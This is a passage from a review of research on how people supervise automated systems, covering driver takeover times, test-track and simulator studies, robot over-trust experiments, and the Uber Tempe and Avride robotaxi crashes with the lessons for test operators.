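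The 6-second average is less reliable than it looks. One experiment recommended a buffer of 15 seconds, and without it the average falls to about 5.3 seconds. More importantly, six of the ten experiments recommended the longest buffer they tested, and two others tested only one. Drivers might have done better with more time, so the average partly reflects which buffers the researchers chose to test. An experiment that varied the buffer directly found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

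Liang and colleagues expect takeover outcomes to improve as the time budget for taking over grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. When the budget is long, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers may also learn to assume that requests are never urgent. One team found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

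The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence against short budgets. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis for future experiments and attribute much of the decline to inconvenience, while safety stays high. In one experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Without better data, a budget a few seconds too long seems much less risky than one a few seconds too short. Designers could reduce the risk of false alarms by telling the driver what lies ahead and how far away it is.

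Recent experiments still mostly give drivers a fixed amount of time to take back control. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, from October 2025, allowed 4 or 5 seconds at speeds from 60 to 100 km/h. *Highly automated driving*, from December 2025, allowed 8 seconds and examined how drivers' attention and mental control affected their success. Neither design can show whether adapting this time to the driver would prevent crashes.

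In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), some participants could sleep on a reclined seat in a simulated car. To wake them, the car raised the seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and then continuously for the last 5 seconds, after which the car came to a standstill. For a sleeping driver, this stop may matter more than the exact length of the warning, because it limits the consequences if the driver doesn't respond.

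### Crashing with eyes on the road

The driver of a Level 2 vehicle may have to notice a problem without a request to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. In two of the experiments, which involved 76 drivers, the car ahead pulled out of the lane after 30 minutes and revealed a stationary object. Twenty-one of these drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

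Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the set-up in more detail. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was secretly controlling it. The car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Drivers could glimpse the object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, about 11 seconds before reaching it. They then lost sight of it behind the leading vehicle until they were about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

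The researchers had told participants that the system could not handle objects in the lane. Most participants had received classroom training, and all received reminders during the drive if they looked away too much. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others and did not steer any earlier. Some drivers without this requirement hit the object without ever touching the wheel.

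Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. About 77% had not realised, or had realised too late, that they needed to intervene. This is an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but predicts that the car will deal with it. A gaze camera and a grip sensor would have classed some of these drivers as attentive.

Attention still played a part. In the half hour before the object appeared, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead less than safe drivers typically did. Others who crashed had stared fixedly at the road or been slow to respond to reminders. A monitoring system that tracked these patterns over a whole drive might identify some drivers at risk, even if it could not detect what they expected in the final three seconds.

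Only drivers who reported high trust crashed. This fits the theory of over-reliance, but drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. A driver who had just crashed may have given a high rating to explain the crash. Ratings from before the event would be stronger evidence.

The 28% crash rate also applies to one difficult event, which the researchers designed to leave little time. It measures the share of errors that people miss, but it would be wrong to use it for a slow drift out of the lane or an obstacle visible from far away. To find out how much of the rate is due to automation, researchers would have to compare it with the rate for people driving manually towards the same object.

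### Simulators and real cars

Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. They found that a simulator's realism had no significant effect on takeover time. The averages were 2.67 seconds for simple desktop simulators, 2.84 seconds for mid-range ones and 2.57 seconds for the group that combined moving simulators with real cars. This suggests that a cheap simulator can often replace an expensive one. The finding is weak evidence about real traffic, because people in a simulator face no risk of injury.

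Liang and colleagues compare simulator results with 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. They calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds for the manufacturers' takeovers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. They conclude that times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. However, the manufacturers' drivers were probably test operators paid to watch the road, whereas many simulator participants were reading or playing games. The difference may therefore come more from the drivers and their tasks than from the simulator.

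Simulators can bias takeover times in both directions. People who feel safe in a simulator may not hurry, and so take over more slowly than they would on the road. But 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people took over about one second faster the second time. This practice can make measured times shorter than those of a private driver who gets a first request after months of uneventful driving.

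Simulators are probably better at showing which conditions slow people down than at measuring exact times. The direction of the main effects seems reliable. In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with automation than in manual driving. They also had a shorter time to collision, which is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or course. Gold and colleagues also found that people responded later after automated driving than in manual driving.

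A test track adds real motion and a real car, but participants in the Swedish study had a test leader and a safety driver behind them and may have assumed that someone would prevent a serious accident. The most informative comparison would have the same drivers perform the same takeover in a simulator and on a track, in random order, and would measure the slowest responses as well as the average. It would need many participants, because a group of 30 will usually not include anyone as slow as the slowest driver in a thousand.

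## Laboratory experiments on trusting a robot that is wrong

In the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots, researchers staged a fire to test whether people would follow a guide robot in an emergency after watching it make mistakes (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). Like volunteers on a test track, the participants may have assumed that somebody would prevent serious harm.

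They recruited 26 volunteers at Georgia Tech and did not tell them about the emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led the volunteer to a conference room, steered by a hidden researcher. For half the volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.
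2. The volunteer filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.
3. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot had its red lights on and was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong a few minutes earlier. A group of 13 is too small to show that nearly everyone would follow a robot after seeing it go wrong. If only 80% of people would, all 13 would still follow it about one time in 18.

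The researchers also tested harder versions with 16 more people. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. R&D World reports that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. The 37 include 11 of the 16 people in the harder versions. In one version, the robot pointed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them did not leave the way they had come in.

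The dark-room test is better evidence of over-reliance than the main experiment, despite its tiny sample. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to the back exit, away from the smoke, so volunteers could reasonably have gone that way even if they didn't trust the robot. Every volunteer had a robot, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen that exit without one.

### Trusting the robot or the experimenters

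The volunteers knew they were taking part in university research, and may have followed the robot because they assumed no researcher would send them into danger. Wagner (2021), who co-wrote the 2016 paper, concedes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that this makes a convincing emergency hard to stage. In a virtual experiment by some of the same researchers, one participant reported trusting the programmers rather than the robot.

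The slides for Wagner's talk on the fire experiment, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. This supports the objection, because people who don't believe there is a fire see no risk in following the robot. But the slides also report that few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot. People who didn't notice the sign couldn't weigh it against the robot's directions, whether or not they believed in the fire.

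Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, avoided the problem by not recruiting anyone in advance. They put a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator made the robot ask passers-by to let it in. The researchers approached people only afterwards, to interview them.

Three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in (19%), as did 10 of 14 groups (71%). The researchers then added a box of cookies and the name of an invented food delivery company to the robot, and 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in (76%). Nobody had any evidence that these additions made the robot safer, so a plausible purpose seems to have been enough to persuade people. Thirteen of the 15 individuals and groups who described the robot as a possible bomb threat still let it in.

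These people were not obeying an experimenter, but they may have assumed that a robot at a university belonged to a harmless student project. They may also be careless about whom they let through doors in general. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 report on US airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The study did not test a human stranger at the same dormitory doors, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is specific to robots.

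### Wrong advice on puzzles and medicine

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether a robot's friendly manner can make up for its mistakes. Eighty students each worked outdoors with a 15 kg robot dog steered by a hidden operator. The student and the dog took turns looking for cubes printed with the key to a code.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, or kept its distance and did not react.

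Each student then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles with four possible answers each. Before the student chose, the dog walked to the answer it recommended, which was wrong on five of the nine puzzles. The researchers had warned the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. To measure reliance, the researchers counted how many of the five wrong recommendations each student followed.

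Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog copied more wrong answers than those whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive, and about as many as those whose dog had been competent. The questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly. The difference in copying only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

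The experiment had no group that worked on the puzzles without a dog, and the dog's errors were on the harder puzzles, so students might have chosen some of the same wrong answers by themselves. This makes it difficult to measure total over-reliance. The groups can still be compared with each other because they all had the same puzzles and the same advice.

Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could use cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust even if it makes occasional errors. This seems unwise for a machine that can injure someone, because the gestures would encourage the worker to rely on the arm without making it more reliable.

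The evidence from care robots is less direct. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a robot reminding a fictional user to take medicine at 4 PM. The user remembers the time as 5 PM. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the time the user remembered.

In some of the videos, the robot said where its information came from. This did not significantly change people's choices, but it changed how they explained the conflict. Half blamed the user's memory when the robot gave no source, but when it gave one, the most common answer was that somebody else had altered the robot's information (35%).

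Wang and colleagues describe the preference for the robot's time as a tendency towards over-trust. The experiment does not establish this, because the robot may have been right. In the version with an explanation, the robot reported that someone had updated the schedule from a family tablet. The participants also took no medicine and were judging a memory they had only heard about. A person who clearly remembers a doctor's instructions might resist more.

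### Apologies and excuses after a mistake

Several experiments examine trust repair, which means restoring a person's trust after a robot makes an error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot in a laboratory. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in another it counted the bricks left in storage. It succeeded once in each task and then failed. After each failure, it showed a sad face and played an apology and a request for a second chance.

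On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, average trust in the delivery task was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. Participants thus regained 44% of the lost trust after the apology, compared with 38% in the counting task. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may reflect the passage of time or answering the same questions again. Ratings of the robot's friendliness recovered more than ratings of its competence, which is sensible because an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better.

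The share of participants willing to give the robot another task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot respond to repeated errors by asking a person to confirm its work. Asking for confirmation would probably improve safety more than a better apology would.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared different messages using robots simulated on a screen. Sixteen people each chose 60 times between sending a robot to deliver medicine and steering it themselves. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from these choices whether each person's trust was high or low. The table shows the estimated effect of each message after a failed delivery.

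| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of any mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, including the fix | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, more often than any message did. Denial was the best way to keep existing trust, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot is at fault.

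The scoring rules raise a further problem. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned on average:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Participants would have scored higher by always steering, because the robot needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. Yet people in the low-trust state sent it about half the time, and those in the high-trust state almost always did. Everyone received the same $12 regardless of score, so they may have been avoiding the effort of steering. Even so, a message that restored their trust would have lowered their scores.

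In a simulated evacuation with 319 participants, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found that a robot's apologies and promises worked if it made them when asking people to trust it again, but not if it made them immediately after its mistake. An apology or promise at the moment of decision can therefore lead people to rely again on a robot that has not improved. Designers could presumably use the same moment to warn people that the fault remains.

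### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust in a robot by giving people questionnaires, counting how often people comply with the robot, timing how long they watch it, or recording how close they stay to it. These measures can conflict for the same person.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) compared people's use of a guide robot with the trust they reported. Participants went through two virtual mazes and decided before each one whether to use the robot. In one experiment, they expected to lose a small bonus if they were slow. Among people whose robot had failed in the first maze, 40% said they trusted it when they made their second choice, but 70% used it again.

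Their comments help explain the gap. Some were curious about what the robot would do, and others thought a bad guide was better than none. Only about half of all participants named money as their main motivation. Compliance therefore overstated trust in this experiment. When the researchers told a new group to act as if they were in a real emergency, about half stopped using the robot after a failure, and reported trust fell by a similar amount.

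People may also comply because they haven't noticed the error. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues used a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. People who don't realise that a robot is failing need better information about what it is doing, and a general warning against over-trust may not help them much.

Questionnaires can be unreliable too. Some pilot participants thought that disagreeing with "I trusted the robot" meant that they actively distrusted it, so the researchers added an option for people whose decision did not involve trust. Wagner also reports that people's accounts of what they did often conflict with their recorded movements. Some set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to follow a crowd, which counting who reached each exit would not show.

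How long people watch a robot and how far they stay from it are harder to fake but also harder to interpret. A person may stare at a robot because they distrust it or because they have never seen one. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, recorded how far people stayed from a guide robot, how fast they moved and how soon they responded to an alarm, in physical trials with nearly 70 people. Someone who walks close behind the robot may trust it, or may just be afraid of losing sight of it in a corridor.

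For safety, the most useful measure is usually what a person does when the robot is wrong, because a questionnaire alone can't show whether someone would step back from a faulty robot arm. Questionnaires can then help explain why the person acted that way, since compliance data alone don't show whether training, a clearer display or more time would help.

### Rejecting a robot that is right

If an experiment included only robot errors, participants who never trusted the robot would seem to have good judgement. In the maze with the bonus, 5 of the 30 people whose robot had guided them efficiently did not use it the second time. Three of the five had no complaint and just wanted to try the maze themselves.

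Wagner describes a virtual evacuation in which under-reliance was much more common. Either one robot led participants all the way to an exit, or several robots stood at junctions and pointed. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed the robots.

| Situation | One robot leads | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
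| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

A quarter of people refused to follow an on-screen robot that had made no mistakes, even with no crowd to distract them. If a robot pointed to the only safe exit in a real fire, people who refused to follow it could die. In contrast, all 26 people followed the physical robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase over-trust, because frightened people shift responsibility to the robot. The low realism scores are evidence against this explanation. People may just find it more awkward to walk away from a robot in the same hallway than from one on a screen.

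For a supervisor, under-reliance often means needless intervention, such as stopping a robot that was about to finish a task safely. To detect it, testers need to mix correct and incorrect robot behaviour and report two numbers:

over-reliance = wrong robot actions the person accepts ÷ all wrong robot actions

under-reliance = correct robot actions the person rejects ÷ all correct robot actions

Suppose one supervisor accepts 10% of a robot's wrong actions and rejects 5% of its correct ones, while another accepts 10% of wrong actions and rejects 60% of correct ones. Both let through the same share of errors, but the second has learned to reject most actions, whether right or wrong. That supervisor may cause new hazards by stopping the machine at bad moments, and colleagues may start to ignore the interventions.

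### From harmless tasks to injuries

None of these experiments put anyone at risk of serious injury, and ethics boards would rightly object if one did. This limits what they can show about physical risk. A student who copies a robot's wrong answer to a puzzle loses nothing, so copying it to save effort may be reasonable. The same student might be far more careful next to a heavy robot arm.

The evidence is mixed on whether low-risk experiments overstate over-reliance. At the start of the virtual mazes, 85% of people chose the robot when a bonus was at stake, against 70% when the researchers described an emergency. This suggests that people are more cautious when they imagine danger. But in the physical building, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot. No simple correction would turn a result from a harmless task into a rate for a dangerous one.

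As in driving simulators, short sessions could understate over-reliance, because the participants had spent at most two hours with their robots. Many participants were students with no training for the task. In most of these experiments, the robot followed a script or a hidden operator's commands, so the results may not apply to a robot that uses a language model to argue for its answer.

Experiments with robots that touch people more closely resemble situations in which people get injured. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that made deliberate errors while feeding and bathing people, and younger adults' trust fell after errors in the feeding task. But participants could only observe the robot, so the experiment measured their attitude and not whether they would have stopped the robot in time.

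To estimate injury risk, testers would also need to know how often the robot makes a dangerous error, how often someone is within reach, and whether that person can get away. Experiments with puzzles and mazes don't measure any of these. They are much better at identifying what makes people rely on a robot for bad reasons, such as a delivery company's logo or a friendly manner. Testers can then vary these features on the real machine.

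Wagner proposes using large simulations to find the most important influences, then testing those in a few realistic physical experiments. The physical experiments would still work only if participants did not expect the emergency. Word spreads quickly at a university, so Wagner advises finishing them within a few days.

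## Road trials with a test operator at the wheel

A test operator on a public road supervises a machine that its developers expect to make mistakes, because one purpose of the trial is to find them. The operator watches the traffic and the machine, sometimes on the same loop for months, and has to take control before an error hurts someone. Pedestrians and other drivers nearby have not agreed to take part. In the model of uncaught errors, developers can put an unfinished machine on the road only because they count on the operator to miss very few of its errors.

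### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a road with street lights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood suggests her judgement was impaired.

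| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
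| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | About to look up |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator steers | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving towards the car's lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen this problem, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

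A camera inside the car showed that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console. In roughly the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout.

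An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact. To stop short of her, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. That left little margin, because the statistical model of takeover times described earlier predicts an average of 1.62 seconds for Level 2 drivers who have heard a request, and this operator would have had to notice the hazard unaided. But slowing down would probably have been enough, because it would have given Herzberg time to get across. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

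Two automatic safeguards could also have helped, but Uber had disabled one and restricted the other. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo believed that the two sets of radars would interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's own system delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

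Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British research centre Thatcham Research recreated the scene on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed down significantly. After the crash, Uber overcame the technical obstacle to leaving Volvo's systems on by changing its radar frequency.

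Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one at the wheel and one recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then moved the recording to a tablet and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber also lost a likely witness to operators' phone use. Managers could watch video from inside the cars, but they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier shifts resembled the one that ended in the crash, a manager would have seen the problem within a few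 minutes of video.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing of the road, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. But she began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so she may simply have been breaking a rule in a boring job. One crash is not enough to show which explanation is right.

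The criminal case concerned only the operator. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

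Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a staff messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its log shows no interaction at that time. In all of these accounts she was looking away from the road, but if her lawyers were right, she was distracted by a tool that Uber employees used for work.

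### Sixteen crashes at Avride

In May 2026 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that offers robotaxi rides through Uber's app in Dallas. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. In every crash, the automated system was driving with an operator in the driver's seat.

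According to The Next Web, the operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. This count may be too low if it comes from Avride's crash reports, because an operator could have braked without the company mentioning it. The opening document does not describe what any operator did, where they were looking or how long they had to act.

The crashes also differ in how much the operator could have done to prevent them. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an online copy of a report to the regulator, describes a crash in which the car hit a stationary dumpster at 17 mph. An attentive operator would presumably have seen the dumpster, but the contact was on the car's right side, where the gap is hardest to judge from the driver's seat. In another report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, an SUV failed to stop properly at a stop sign and struck the rear left of the Avride car. The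 operator may have been unable to prevent that crash.

Avride gave its own explanation for some of the crashes when it recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August 2026. In the form it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride says the system could move sideways towards a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, leaving the operator too little time to prevent a collision. The company had finished installing corrected software by 27 April, before the investigation opened. A further update warns the operator of a likely collision during a sideways move.

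If this account is right, better attention would not have prevented some of these crashes, and the operator was a poor safeguard against this type of error. But it is a company's account of its own product, and it does not cover the crashes involving failures to slow down or stationary objects. In those cases, the operators may have been distracted, acted too late, or expected the car to react, as many drivers did in the Swedish test-track experiments.

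The number of crashes is also a poor measure of how well the operators supervised, because it leaves out the collisions they prevented. They would have missed 1.6% of the dangerous errors if they had prevented 984 other collisions, but half if they had prevented only 16. Avride's filing mentions records of disengagements and near misses that could help to assess their supervision, but does not include them. It also refers to 21 incidents instead of 16, without explaining the difference.

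Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate either without knowing how far the cars drove, and IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers, notes that no national rule requires this to be reported. The same gaps affect other companies' trials, such as Tesla's. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes two crashes in which a robotaxi was being driven remotely with a monitor behind the wheel.

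### What disengagement counts measure

Test fleets produce far more disengagements than crashes, so it is tempting to treat a falling number of disengagements per kilometre as proof that a car is becoming safer. But the count combines several things:

disengagements = machine errors the operator catches + unnecessary takeovers + disengagements the machine starts

Only the first term counts errors that a person corrected, and it depends on the operator as well as the machine. Suppose two operators supervise identical cars, each of which makes 100 dangerous errors over the same distance. The first operator catches 99 errors and takes over unnecessarily 200 times. The second catches 80 and takes over unnecessarily 20 times. If the cars start no disengagements themselves, the first car has 299 disengagements and the second has 100. The second car looks about three times as good, although its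 operator missed 20 errors and the first operator missed only one.

The Tempe trip shows that a low count can be misleading. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She switched it back on ten seconds later and did not take over again until 0.02 seconds before impact. Her prompt response to the alert was not evidence that she would notice a hazard without one.

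Most disengagements have little to do with danger. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report that more than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements would not have led to any contact. They count every switch out of automated driving, whereas California's rules count only certain safety-relevant ones, so figures that use different definitions are not comparable. A company can also lower its count by choosing easier roads or by telling operators to wait longer before they step in, though waiting longer would make the trial more dangerous.

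In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. They estimate the rate of crashes or deaths directly, by combining the distance driven with evidence from before the trial. If engineers start out 80% confident that a car crashes less than once per million km, about 173,000 km without a crash would make them 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100,000 km, even under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit their initial belief.

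The classical calculation used earlier for uncaught errors gives about 300,000 km, but it ignores such prior evidence and defines confidence differently. The shorter distance is only as trustworthy as the initial 80%. If an operator was in the car, the result applies to the car and operator together, so it does not justify removing the operator.

### Simulating the drive without the operator

To find out what the machine would have done alone, developers simulate the seconds after a takeover as if the operator had not intervened. This is called counterfactual simulation. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's method:

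1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment before the takeover. They use the same software version that was driving at the time.
2. The simulator calculates where the car would have gone.
3. It checks whether the car's path would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
4. If so, a model of human behaviour replaces the recorded path and estimates how that person would have braked or swerved.
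5. If the two still touch, engineers estimate how severe the contact would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The fourth step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never has to brake. If the simulation kept that driver's recorded speed, it might show a rear-end collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

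Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles driven with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, and also reported on 65,000 miles without them. It found 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Without simulation, the record would have left out those 29, including five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag did or would have inflated. Simulation can thus estimate what operators prevented, and the public record on Avride lacks such an estimate.

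The estimate depends heavily on how Waymo models other people. For these results, the model produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how quickly they notice and react. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 10 metres before braking, which can turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that future models may produce different outcomes. Because the models are Waymo's own, outsiders cannot easily check whether the assumed drivers are too skilful. The sensor data are another source of error because they were recorded on the path the operator drove, and they fit the simulated path less well as the two diverge.

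The best check would compare the predicted contacts with those that occur when the same software drives without an operator. Waymo's early driverless mileage was too small for this. At the rate found with operators, 65,000 miles would produce about half a contact, so the one driverless collision Waymo had reported neither supports nor undermines the method. IIHS puts the company's mileage in Phoenix at 20.9 million in 2024, which would be more than enough for a comparison, but the software and the area it covers have changed since 2019.

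### Crews, shifts, training and attention alerts

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it introduced several safeguards for operators. The NTSB considers them a start toward correcting the earlier failings but gives no measurements of their effect, so the case for each depends largely on whether it would have helped in the Tempe crash.

A second person in the car can spot hazards and may discourage the driver from using a phone. In Uber's original crews, that person was often busy on a laptop. Uber's new rules made them a backup observer as well as a recorder of events. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, also used pairs at the time, according to Fortune (2019). A colleague would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show, but two people on a quiet route may also start to chat or rely on each other to watch the road. A company could test whether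 the second person helps by randomly assigning one or two operators to each car on a closed course and counting the staged errors each crew misses.

**Shift limits.** Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. It cut this to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2. The change is sensible, but it would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened about 45 minutes into the operator's driving that evening. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Bainbridge cites a half-hour limit on how long people can watch effectively, which suggests that two hours without a break is still too long.

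**Training with injected faults.** An instructor makes the car err on purpose on a closed course, for instance by drifting out of its lane, to see whether the trainee notices the error and handles it well. Before the crash, Uber's course included staged obstacles, such as motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. The Tempe operator had completed this course, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. She was not looking when the pedestrian appeared.

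A trainee who knows that a fault is coming will watch for it, so a more realistic test would insert one without notice after an hour or more of uneventful driving. Even a trainee who does well on that test may not stay vigilant. Practice did little to overcome complacency in the laboratory studies, and companies cannot safely repeat the training by inserting faults in public traffic.

Uber's new camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. In the Tempe crash, a chime three seconds into the operator's final glance away from the road would have left her only about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake hard enough to stop. The system would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when it could have reported the 26.5-second glance and given a supervisor more than 20 minutes to call the car in.

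A gaze camera would help less with an operator who watches the road but expects the car to react. Uber also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which cuts braking distance to less than a third and gives even an operator who reacts slowly a better chance of stopping in time.

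## Observation and interviews of drivers using partial automation

Private drivers of Level 2 cars do a job similar to that of test operators, but without training or managers who can review video of their work. Researchers study these drivers by recording ordinary trips, interviewing owners, and comparing the crash records of cars with and without partial automation.

### Takeovers on ordinary roads

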